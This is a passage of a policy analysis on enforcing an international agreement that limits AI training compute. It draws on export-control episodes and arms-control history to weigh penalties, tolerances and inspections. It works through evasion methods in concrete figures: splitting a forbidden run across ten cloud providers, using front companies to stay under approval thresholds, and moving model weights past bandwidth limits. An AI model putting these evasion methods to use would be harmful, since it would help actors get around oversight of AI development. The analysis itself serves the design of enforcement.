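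A rule written quickly is likely to contain gaps, but months of consultation give buyers time to act first. When businesses complained that the 2022 rule had arrived without enough consultation, the Bureau replied that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment, and admitted that it had expected some unintended effects. Closing a gap later does not recover chips already sold. DeepSeek published V3, which it trained on H800s, more than a year after the United States had restricted that chip.

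### One run across ten providers

A defector can also rent from many providers so that none of them sees anything large. Suppose a customer wants to run 10^24 FLOP and rents 100 H100s from each of ten cloud companies for 29 days. Each company sees:

100 chips × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 2.5 million seconds = 10^23 FLOP

Scher and colleagues' draft applies the prohibition to the whole run, so splitting it would make the violation harder to see but would not make the run lawful. Each of these ten shares is also ten times the size at which the draft requires approval. The customer would need more than 100 providers to keep every share below that level. Otherwise, it could apply for approval under ten company names, describing each share as a separate small model.

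The number of pieces a defector must split the work into depends on the ratio between the ban and the approval level. In both Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals, the ban is 100 times the approval level. Al Ramiah's proposal sets a ban but no lower reporting level, so two providers would be enough to keep each share under 10^25.

The drawback of splitting a run depends on how the customer does it. If all ten sites train at once, they have to exchange updates over ordinary networks, which are far slower than the cables inside a data centre. Some methods let each site work alone for long stretches and combine results only occasionally, but they usually need more computation to reach the same quality. If 20% of the computation is wasted and an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, the run would cost about $2.1 million instead of $1.7 million, which is unlikely to deter a government or a large company.

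The customer can avoid most of that loss by using the providers in turn. It trains at one site, copies the saved model to the next and continues. But with the same 100 chips at each site, the run takes ten times as long, nearly ten months, which gives the enforcer more time to find it.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought a state breaking a training limit would probably spread the work across several sites. They gave the example of a site with 5,000 chips that might take part in a larger run, and concluded that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. They also proposed a physical limit on how fast data can enter or leave a group of, for example, 128 chips. Chips inside the group could exchange data quickly, but the outside connection would be too slow for training updates, though fast enough for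 text answers to users.

Such a limit would make simultaneous training across sites very inefficient, but it would be less effective against a customer that used the sites one after another. At 4 megabytes per second, a saved model of one terabyte could be transferred out in about three days, and the customer would need to move it only nine times.

### Adding up by customer

An enforcer could detect a split training run by adding up what each final customer uses across all providers. Every provider would have to identify its customers and their owners, so that one company could not appear as several. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report those training large models. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposed reporting requirement a year later. The Bureau says the January 2026 licence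 terms for chips sold to China also require checks against unauthorised remote access.

Providers would then have to send their figures to one place. Voluntary reports of suspicious customers, as in the Cloud Security Act, would not reveal a training run split across providers, because renting 100 chips for a month looks like normal business to each of them. The enforcer would need routine reports on ordinary customers from every country with a cloud industry, but providers in countries outside the agreement would have no duty to report.

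A customer's total computing use is also only a rough indicator of a violation. A company that rents 80 H100s all year uses more than 10^24 FLOP, even if it trains only small models such as spam filters. An enforcer that treated every such total as a violation would accuse many universities, banks and software firms. Inspectors could use the totals to choose which customers to examine more closely, but they would still have to establish whether a customer's separate jobs belonged to one training run.

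A limit on training compute requires a common definition of a training run. A developer might train a model to just under the limit, release it, and later continue from the saved copy under a new name. Another might train two models separately and merge them, or use one model to generate training data for the next. A workable definition would probably count all the computation that went into the final model's weights, wherever it took place. The European Union's AI Act similarly counts cumulative training compute. The definition would still have to specify whether to include failed attempts, experiments and the computation used to make synthetic data.

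Scher and Thiergart call their version of this idea "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors verify the register, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. To apply the same method to a customer of ten providers, inspectors would compare the customer's records at all ten and look for a saved model that leaves one provider and arrives at another.

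A register of companies' computing use would show competitors when a developer was starting a large project, how much it was spending and which provider it depended on. Checking whether separate jobs were part of one project could mean examining code, training data or the model itself. In an agreement between the United States and China, each government would worry that the other's inspectors were collecting commercial or military intelligence. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning samples of work in a data centre that all sides trust, but acknowledge that building one would be "a tall order". An enforcer could reduce the exposure by recording only coded customer names and chip-hours in the register, and opening a customer's details only once its total passed the limit. But a customer with a convincing front company for each provider would stay below the limit under every name, so its details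 would never be opened.

### Test or ordinary compliance

Companies routinely design products around legal limits, and numerical limits encourage this. Nvidia had customers in China, shareholders to answer to and a published limit to design around, which is enough to explain the A800. It also announced the chip openly and sold it under its own name, which a defector trying to avoid attention would not have done.

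A weaker chip sold lawfully can still show others how enforcement works. Whether or not Nvidia intended it, Chinese buyers and officials could learn from the A800 and H20 that Washington took more than a year to close a gap, that a cabinet secretary's threat of next-day action could go unfulfilled, and that commercial pressure could reverse a ban. Under a compute agreement, a workaround is stronger evidence that a party is testing enforcement if that party is bound by the agreement, moves to a new gap whenever the enforcer closes one, and hides how the arrangement works. Enforcers should want firms to ask for a ruling before they sell.

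States have a stricter duty than companies because Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires them to perform their treaties in good faith. A company can argue that it followed the wording of an export rule, but a government could not convincingly make that argument about a treaty it had signed if it had helped its national developer spread a forbidden run over ten foreign providers.

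Industry's main complaint is that broad rules restrict harmless business. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) objected that the rule covered many mainstream products regardless of their use or cluster size. Commenters on the 2022 controls told the Bureau that complicated rules lead smaller firms to break them by mistake or refuse lawful sales. A member of Congress passed on one constituent's fear that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace the American products the rules excluded. Another complaint is that the rules are unstable. Nvidia built the H20 to comply with one version of them and faced billions of dollars in charges when the government changed them.

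The November rule has reopened this argument. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed it as closing loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). Morrison Foerster, which advises companies, called the Bureau's statements about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable". The Bureau's opinions of 2009 and 2014 support the firms on this point, because anyone who read them could reasonably have concluded that renting was allowed.

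The firm also advised data-centre operators to consider whether the rule would count their sites together, and whether to separate computing power for Chinese customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice and following it would be lawful, but it gave companies reason to work out the rule's limits within days of its publication. The Bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and existing providers have until mid-February to obtain licences, so the Bureau can still adjust the threshold before many operators have arranged their business around it.

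## What happens after a violation is detected

Enforcers have often known about violations for years without stopping them. The strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem in his 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?". The great powers were then negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and most of the argument was about whether instruments could detect a secret explosion. Iklé thought detection alone might not deter cheating. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts his warning that a government sure of being caught might still cheat if it expected to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

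### Iklé's four consequences

A year earlier, Iklé had argued in the RAND study *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a violator only if the violator fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He examined four consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go beyond restoration.

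In "After Detection—What?" (1961), Fred Iklé expected little from world opinion because the public forgets quickly. A small test of a compute agreement would get little public attention to begin with, since few newspapers would cover the discovery of 17 undeclared chips for more than a day.

He thought political and economic sanctions would be more useful, but that they would restrain cautious violators more than adventurous ones. He also doubted that governments would keep them up, because the injured country might care more about its long-term policies than about "countering an accomplished evasion". That describes Britain, France and Germany's position on Iran fairly well.

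Restoration means that the injured country builds whatever the agreement had stopped it from building. Iklé summed up the cheater's view of this as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Suppose a violation gains 10 if it goes undetected and 0 if it is caught, because the enforcer only restores the balance. Even with a 90% chance of being caught, the violator gains 1 on average, and no chance of detection makes the average gain negative. To deter the violation, the enforcer has to leave a violator it catches worse off than if it had complied, by more than about 1.1 if the chance of detection is 90% and by more than 10 if it is 50%.

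In a compute agreement, restoration would mean that the other parties trained a model as large as the forbidden one. That would take weeks or months, and if they had signed because they thought such models dangerous, they would be adding to the danger. Roberts describes the same difficulty with biological weapons. The United States gave up its biological arsenal in 1969 and was not going to rebuild it in response to Russian cheating.

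The remaining responses go beyond restoration, and Iklé thought they were the best deterrent. A proven violation should convince the injured countries that the violator's intentions are hostile, and they should respond by out-building it, so that it ends up worse off despite its short-term gain. But this requires what Iklé called a "double sacrifice" from the injured countries, which have to pay for more weapons and risk a sharper arms race. Governments might accept that after a large breach, but they are unlikely to accept it over a single server room, and a defector would know this when choosing the size of its first test.

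### How the question fared by 2001

Roberts reviewed the problem forty years later and found that governments had created many institutions and procedures for dealing with it. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with their own compliance bodies, and the Security Council had become the final judge of serious violations. Sanctions had also improved and could now target individual companies. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to bring North Korea to the 1994 deal that froze its plutonium programme.

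Roberts found few cases in which a violating country was brought back into compliance without a change of regime. One reason was the shift from two-party treaties to treaties with many members. Soviet cheating directly threatened the United States, but Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's cheating, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's. Members may not form a coalition to punish cheating that does not endanger most of them.

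Another reason was doubt about evidence. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Asia. It failed to convince American allies, who trusted later American accusations less. Roberts adds that other governments may find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to act on it. A coalition enforcing a compute agreement would face the same temptation whenever a power reading was ambiguous.

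Iraq was his main example of a coalition becoming divided. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council agreed that Iraq must give up its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes, and for several years it backed the inspectors. Then some permanent members wanted to resume the oil trade. American leaders also hinted that sanctions would stay until Saddam Hussein fell, even if the inspectors found Iraq free of banned weapons. These hints removed much of Iraq's reason to comply. By early 1998 Iraq had divided the Council enough to prevent military action.

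North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, much as Roberts feared, but Iraq complicates his account. American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles of chemical weapons and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared ones in 1991. The pressure had largely worked without the enforcers knowing it. A compute agreement could go wrong in the same way, because a state that has deleted a forbidden model cannot easily prove it.

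### A veto: the North Korea panel

Enforcement of the sanctions on North Korea stalled in stages. The Security Council imposed them in 2006 and set up a panel of experts in 2009 to investigate breaches. The panel published reports naming ships, companies and banks, and the Council renewed its mandate each year. In May 2022 Russia and China vetoed new sanctions over North Korean missile launches. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, although thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted for it and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April.

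Russia had wanted the Council to set an end date for the sanctions themselves. It also had a more immediate interest in ending the panel's work, because the panel was looking into reports that North Korea was supplying weapons for Russia's war in Ukraine. As a permanent member, Russia was able to close down an investigation that had begun to concern its own conduct.

The sanctions stayed in force because lifting them would require a Council vote, which the United States could block. The panel's mandate, however, needed a vote to continue and lapsed without one. The Iran snapback worked the other way, with sanctions returning unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

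In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team outside the UN to replace the UN panel that had monitored sanctions on North Korea. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between Russia and North Korea. The team can publish what its members know, but it has no UN mandate, so a government that dislikes its findings can dismiss them as the opinion of the United States and ten of its partners.

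A defector that saw the panel close could reasonably conclude that an official monitor lasts only as long as every state able to block its renewal consents to it. It could not conclude much about the resolve of the other members, since thirteen of them had voted to renew the panel. It also could not assume that Russia would protect any violator, because Russia had voted for the North Korea sanctions from 2006 to 2017 and changed course once it had something to gain from the violations. Under a compute agreement, the United States and China would be the states most likely to demand a veto and also the two most capable of a large breach. With a veto, either could end an inquiry into itself.

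### Retaliation: the subsidiaries rule

Retaliation can stop enforcement even when a government can act without anyone else's vote. Until September 2025, a company on the US Entity List could often buy American technology through an unlisted subsidiary. On 29 September, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The rule closed a known loophole and matched the Treasury's practice on financial sanctions, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year* (2025). The Bureau later suspended the rule for a year.

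Ten days later, China greatly widened its export controls on rare earths. It dominates the supply of these metals, which manufacturers need for magnets in cars, weapons and industrial machinery. Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, and on 10 November the Bureau suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, after six weeks in force. In exchange, China suspended its new controls, according to Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* (2025). The Bureau's suspension covered subsidiaries of listed companies in every country, although the deal was only with China, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025).

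The rule would have returned automatically when the year ended, but the Bureau extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, in a notice that gives no reason and does not mention China (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026)). China extended the pause on its rare-earth controls to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It also extended the suspension of its export controls on 16 American organisations, which Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) links to the trade consultations. By January, the American rule will have been suspended for ten times as long as it was in force.

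A defector could learn from this that China can retaliate strongly enough to make Washington suspend a rule, and that setting a date for the rule to return automatically does not bind a government that can amend its own regulations. It could also learn which kind of threat works, and that may be more useful.

The episode shows less about how Washington would treat a violation, because the United States withdrew a new restriction that China had never accepted, and received something in return, rather than letting off a company it had caught. The two-month extension was part of a broader package from the September summit, which also included talks on cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods, a coal deal and plans for communication on AI (The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026)). The rule also mattered less for AI chips than for other goods,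 because the most advanced chips had needed a licence since 2023 for any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated.

A Chinese buyer that took the extension as a sign of general US retreat would have been wrong within a week. On 15 November, six days after the extension took effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule on rented computing power that tightened the limits on Chinese companies. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen four days later, AI chips and export controls were still in dispute (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

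### Rival interests: the H200 decision

A government sometimes undermines its own enforcement because it values another goal more. On 8 December 2025, the Justice Department announced the Gatekeeper case against a network smuggling H100s and H200s. The same day, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes the interests behind the decision. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months, and Trump had recently met Xi. The government also earned money from a 25% tariff on the chips, which pass through the United States on their way to China. Washington later approved sales to ten Chinese companies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler had pressed staff to speed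 up the approvals. Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the limits.

China then became the main obstacle. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August 2026, under import licences that Beijing issued case by case. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, about 85 times the number the Gatekeeper network had ordered. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

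A defector could infer from the two announcements of 8 December that the United States may legalise a sale when a large company wants it and it would help a trade negotiation, even if Washington generally takes its own rules seriously. A buyer that expects this has reason to wait, or to smuggle small amounts in the meantime and hope that a penalty will seem pointless once the sales are legal.

But the government continued to prosecute smugglers. It brought the Supermicro charges in March 2026 and charged the Megaspeed executive in December, exactly a year after the H200 decision. A licensed sale also gives Washington a record and a tariff payment, which it doesn't get when chips are smuggled. Licensing sales is therefore different from ignoring smuggling, even if one objects to the H200 policy.

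The decision is also weak evidence of the whole government's resolve, because the government is divided. Trump stepped in to save Huang's career in November 2026, which intensified the argument in Washington over China's access to chips, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* (2026). A defector that judged American resolve by the Commerce Department's licences would reach a different conclusion from one that judged it by the Justice Department's indictments, and an election could change either conclusion.

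### How much a concession reveals

A defector should draw much stronger conclusions from some concessions than from others. Take the earlier example, in which a defector thinks the enforcer is 60% likely to be resolute and would commit a large breach only if that estimate fell below 50%. Suppose resolute governments give up a rule as part of a trade in 60% of cases where the other side offers one, because trades are often worth making, and weak governments do so in 80%. After seeing such a trade, the defector's estimate falls to:

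(0.6 × 0.6) ÷ (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 53%

The large breach is still a bad bet. But if the government drops the rule and gets nothing in return, the breach becomes very attractive. Resolute governments do this in only 10% of cases and weak ones in 80%, so the defector's estimate of the chance that the government is resolute falls to 16%.

The defector therefore has to know what the enforcer received, but part of a bargain is often private. The suspension of the subsidiaries rule looks like a trade because both governments published what they conceded and gave the concessions the same expiry date. The H200 decision is harder to judge. It followed a summit, but neither government has published anything that China gave specifically for it, and China's reluctance to import the chips suggests it gave little in return.

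Officials who know they made a sensible trade may also wrongly assume that everyone else sees it that way. A company in a third country, or a state deciding whether to run its own first test, may see only that Washington wrote a rule and then shelved it.

### Managing violations or punishing them

Iklé assumed that a violator chooses to cheat. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, American lawyers who had both served in government, disputed that this is generally true. They argued that states keep most of their treaty commitments most of the time, because governments negotiate terms they can accept, find it easier to follow a standing rule than to keep reconsidering it, and think agreements ought to be kept.

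On this view, most violations have causes other than a decision to cheat. Treaty wording is often vague, some governments lack the money or administrative control to do what they promised, and a treaty may require changes that take years. The Chayeses recommended managing such violations through reporting, consultation, technical help and rulings on unclear terms. They thought sanctions were expensive for those who impose them and hard to sustain, and noted that few treaties provide for them.

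In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that compliance was generally high and punishment rare, but thought this was because most treaties ask states to do little more than they would have done anyway. They called a treaty "deep" if it requires a large departure from what states would otherwise do. A state gains more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so heavier punishment is needed to deter it.

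Some invented numbers show how quickly this grows. Suppose two states each restrain themselves by an amount *d*. Each year, the restraint costs a state *d*² and the other side's restraint is worth 4*d* to it. A state that cheats for a year saves *d*². If the other side responds by suspending the agreement, the cheater loses 4*d* − *d*² for every year the suspension lasts, so the suspension must last longer than:

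*d*² ÷ (4*d* − *d*²) = *d* ÷ (4 − *d*) years

Raising *d* from 1 to 2 increases the agreement's value to each side from 3 a year to 4, its maximum, but it also lengthens the suspension needed to deter a violation from four months to a full year. At *d* = 2, the punishing state also loses 4 a year while the agreement is suspended, which is a version of Iklé's double sacrifice.

MIRI's draft is deep in this sense, because it would forbid training models that companies were already selling in 2025. High compliance with shallower treaties is therefore weak evidence that governments would comply with it without penalties. However, the evidence from Downs and his co-authors is also limited, because measuring a treaty's depth requires knowing what states would have done without it, which nobody can observe. They also show that deep agreements need enforcement, but not that enforcement would work.

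In *Regime Design Matters* (1994), the political scientist Ronald Mitchell compared two rules against oil pollution from tankers. Crews often ignored limits on how much oil they could discharge at sea, where nobody could see them. But owners almost always fitted the expensive separate ballast tanks that a later rule required. Port inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, and a ship without them risked being unable to trade. The case supports something from each side, since the tank rule worked because it was clear and easy to check, as the Chayeses would expect, and because it had a penalty behind it.

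Management suits tests that depend on an unclear rule. If an operator declares chips late, or links two small clusters and asks whether they count as one, the useful response is a ruling, perhaps with help to fix the records. This also works on an operator that is probing deliberately, because it cannot plead confusion the next time and has learned only that the enforcer is paying attention. The Standing Consultative Commission got similar results in the 1970s, when suspicious Soviet radar activity stopped soon after the Americans asked about it.

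Managing violations through consultation and technical help works poorly against tests of resolve. A state that turns inspectors away from a building knows the rule and can obey it, so consultation only gives it more time. Russia used six years of talks over its 9M729 missile to finish testing it and put it into service. Management doesn't work on smuggling networks either, because they have no commitments to clarify and could use technical help for smuggling.

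Enforcement handles those cases better, provided that the enforcer will really use the penalty. It does worse with accidents and weak evidence. An operator that expects a heavy fine for every counting mistake has reason to hide its mistakes, and the enforcer then loses voluntary admissions, which are among the best signs of good faith.

The two approaches can be used in sequence, with a ruling and an offer of help first, then a penalty if the violation continues. If a state repeats a violation after receiving both the ruling and the help, the Chayeses' explanations no longer account for it. But this sequence takes time, and a few hundred hidden H100s could finish the run that MIRI's draft forbids in about three months. The enforcer would therefore have to stop the chips while it was still asking what they were for.

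## How an agreement could answer tests

Research on verification offers little help with that problem, because most of it stops at detection. Koopmanschap and Barten's paper, for example, leaves to later work who would run the control regime, what would trigger a response and how members would settle disputes, though they think the answers will determine whether enforcement works in practice.

An agreement can discourage tests by making the tester lose more or learn less. If every member knows in advance that a given violation leads to a given response within a set number of days, the tester learns little from the response about how resolute the members are. Most available measures do some of both, and several conflict with each other.

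### A published tolerance

A tolerance band is a published range within which a discrepancy only requires correcting the records. It spares honest operators from accusations over counting errors and lets inspectors concentrate on larger gaps. The Soviet–American understanding on the 150-kiloton limit tolerated "slight" breaches but did not define "slight" numerically.

A compute agreement should state the tolerance band as a number of chips, because a fixed percentage allows more chips at larger sites. Two per cent is 20 chips at a site with 1,000 H100s and 2,000 chips at a site with 100,000. In about two weeks, 2,000 H100s could finish a training run that MIRI's draft forbids.

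The band also needs a yearly limit, or a defector could take nearly the full allowance every month. Suppose a site may be 100 chips short in any month but only 300 short over a year. Someone who removes 90 chips a month stays below the monthly limit on average but exceeds the yearly limit in the fourth month.

The total has to cover a whole country, because otherwise a state with ten sites could lose 300 chips at each. But honest errors also add up across sites. If each site's monthly balance has a random error with a standard deviation of 30 chips, the combined error of ten honest sites over a year has a standard deviation of about 330. To keep the false alarm risk at 5%, the members would have to allow the country a total of about 540 chips. That is more than the 320 a defector needs to finish MIRI's forbidden run in 90 days, though it would hardly matter under Miotti's or Aguirre's limits.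 Under a low limit, the members can allow a tolerance only if they first make the records more accurate.

### Penalties that rise but leave something in reserve

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for generations, and listed graduated sanctions among the features that the lasting ones had in common. First offenders usually paid little, and repeat offenders paid much more. In some Japanese villages, guards who caught someone gathering on common land out of season settled the matter for cash or sake. The small penalty showed the offender that somebody was watching and reassured everyone else that the rules applied, without driving out a neighbour who had had a bad year.

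Under a compute agreement, a company that failed to declare 20 chips might pay a fine equal to their price, about $600,000, for a first violation. For a second, it might lose the chips and pay double the fine, and for a third, lose its licence to run a data centre. Violations would have to count against the state as well as the company, or a defector could run each test through a new company and always face the lowest penalty.

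Ostrom's villagers met each other constantly, and one offence rarely did lasting damage. A state might need only one violation to get what it wants, and a low first penalty does little to deter a test. In the earlier worked example, the enforcer could deter a test only with a penalty more than seven times what the violation was worth. A small first penalty is safer if the members have fixed the whole scale of penalties beforehand, because a defector learns nothing from it about how they will treat a larger breach.

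The upper end of the scale raises the problem of marginal deterrence, which the economist George Stigler described in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970). If a thief will lose a hand for stealing five dollars, he may as well steal five thousand. Lawmakers therefore have to reserve harsher punishments for larger crimes.

Suppose that 17 undeclared chips are worth 1 to a defector, a forbidden training run is worth 10, and the enforcer has a 50% chance of catching either violation. With a flat penalty of 20, the expected penalty is 10 in both cases, so a defector starting from nothing doesn't gain on average by breaking the rules. But a defector that already holds the chips faces the same expected penalty whether or not it trains the model, and training brings it an extra 9. A penalty of 3 for the chips and 25 for the run works better. Holding the chips still loses the defector 0.5 on average,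 and training the model adds 9 to its gain but 11 to its expected penalty.

There is a limit to how severely an enforcer can punish a defector, so raising the penalty for a test leaves less additional punishment for a breach. The enforcer can restore some of that difference by rewarding a defector that stops, for instance by refunding part of a fine to an operator that surrenders its chips and logs before completing a run.

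### First steps without a vote

If the first response needs a political decision, a defector can learn from that decision how the enforcer reacts to violations. The agreement could instead make the response automatic, so that any shortfall above the tolerance doubles inspections at the site and stops new chip deliveries to its operator until someone explains the shortfall. An operator missing 100 chips, worth about $3 million, might be waiting for 10,000 new ones worth about $310 million. It would have a strong reason to search its storerooms, and the enforcer could lift the freeze within a day if the records were wrong. Since a few factories make nearly all advanced chips, the enforcer could stop deliveries without entering the operator's country.

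A freeze has little effect on a defector that already has the chips it needs, or on a state whose own factories could keep supplying it in violation of the agreement. It also harms the seller, who has done nothing wrong.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) apply the idea of an automatic trigger to inspections in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* They examined 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international body about ten times as often as treaties between two states, and those bodies relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other. They propose a network that monitors power grids, chip exports and cloud use. An anomaly would start an inspection, so no government would have to accuse another.

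False alarms limit how far an agreement can take this. Suppose the network monitors 1,000 sites and wrongly flags each honest site in 1% of months. It will raise about 120 false alarms a year, and if it also catches five real violations, only one alarm in 25 will be genuine. If the network required two independent signals before raising an alarm, it would raise about one false alarm a year, but a defector could then avoid detection by suppressing either signal.

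A single anomaly should trigger a request for records, and a second should trigger an inspection. The enforcer will have few inspectors, because people with the right skills can earn more at AI companies. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of arms control inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### Questions with a deadline

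Private consultation lets a party give an innocent explanation if it has one, or otherwise stop quietly. The Soviet Union seems to have stopped this way more than once in the 1970s. Consultation also gives a defector time. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* limits the delay by requiring a state to answer a question about its compliance within 10 days. If the accuser finds the answer inadequate, it can ask for a further explanation and for a group of experts to examine the evidence. If the doubt remains after 60 days, it can request a special session of all the members.

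Some members have used the first part of this procedure, formally asking Sudan to explain reports that its army stockpiled and used chlorine weapons, according to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), a Chinese-language report from Russian state media. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) reported that the convention's Executive Council was still examining the allegations at the end of November. Sudan will lose its seat on the council in May 2027, but this may be ordinary rotation, since Rwanda will lose its seat then too.

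Ten days is too long to wait for an answer from a large data centre, since a site with 10,000 H100s could pass MIRI's training limit in three. A compute agreement would have to combine the question with a freeze. Until the operator answered, it would keep the disputed chips in place and either switch them off or run them only under observation. This is tolerable for an honest operator, since 400 idle chips cost $24,000 a day at a rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour.

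The deadline also needs a consequence, or governments may extend it, as the Europeans did with Iran in 2020. An agreement could move the case to the next step after silence or an inadequate answer, unless the members vote to stop it. The talks could stay private, but the enforcer should publish the outcome later to deter others.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

Under the chemical weapons rules, any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. The host may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. The 41-member Executive Council can cancel the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if three-quarters of its members find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The host may shield secrets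 unrelated to chemical weapons, and an accuser that abuses the procedure may have to pay for the inspection.

Since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, no member has requested a challenge inspection. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the early years but never used the procedure. In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma, an American-led coalition bombed sites it linked to Syria's weapons programme. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to set a precedent by using the procedure and to spell out which rights a violator would lose.

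Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame politics, observing that nobody requests these inspections when the suspect has a powerful patron. A patron would need 31 votes to block a request, so the rules are not the obstacle, but the patron can still punish the accuser.

An accuser also has to submit the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal how it obtained that information. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspect can present the result as proof of innocence. This risk is considerable because the host can wait up to 108 hours after the team arrives before letting it into the site. Each year without a request makes the first one a more serious accusation. Governments rarely explain why they did not request an inspection, so this account is partly inference.

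The same fears would apply to hidden chips, which are easy to move. The 320 H100s needed for a 90-day run fill 40 servers, which one lorry could carry. An operator with a day's warning could move them before inspectors arrived.

Short-notice inspections have become routine where treaties set a quota for them. Because these inspections would happen anyway, carrying one out doesn't imply an accusation. In 1986 European and North American states adopted rules on military exercises that included inspections no state could refuse, and within a year American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk. New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 inspections a year.

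A compute agreement could require each major party to carry out, say, 12 short-notice inspections a year, choosing some sites at random and others on suspicion without revealing which. This would also protect sources, since an inspection prompted by a tip-off would look the same as a random one. But 12 visits would cover only a small share of the possible sites in a country with thousands of buildings that could hold a small cluster, and every visit would give the inspecting state a chance to spy.

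### Suspending obligations and restoring penalties

International law already lets a state suspend all or part of a treaty when another party seriously breaches it. The state does not need anyone else's vote, but the obligation it suspends usually protected both sides. Russia blocked New START inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the next year. The United States responded by withholding its own data and barring Russian inspectors, so each government knew less about the other's weapons.

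If China refused an inspection of a data centre and the United States refused one in return, the same would happen. Suspending the training limit would be even worse. Members can more safely suspend benefits, such as chip deliveries, access to foreign cloud services or a vote in the treaty's council.

Members of the chemical weapons treaty took away Syria's voting rights in April 2021, four years after the attacks that prompted the decision. They restored those rights in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The penalty was easy to reverse, but Bashar al-Assad's government never met the conditions for lifting it and fell in 2024 for other reasons.

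Snapback requires an earlier penalty to restore, and a new agreement might start without one. If the United States eased its controls on chips for China as part of a bargain, it could suspend them instead of repealing them. China could do the same with its controls on rare earths. Each side could then restore its controls as a penalty without the other's consent.

These controls could return a quarter at a time, with the first step cutting the number of chips a violator may import by 25%, whereas the UN sanctions on Iran returned all at once. But a government can decline to use its own automatic rule, as the United States did when it extended the suspension of its subsidiaries rule. The penalty would also weaken as China made more of its own chips.

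### What MIRI's draft provides

MIRI's November 2025 draft agreement is unusual in setting out what happens when one state suspects another of a violation. The accuser notifies the suspected state, the agreement's Executive Council and the head of its technical body. The suspected state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If this doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can take the case to the Council. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls protective actions.

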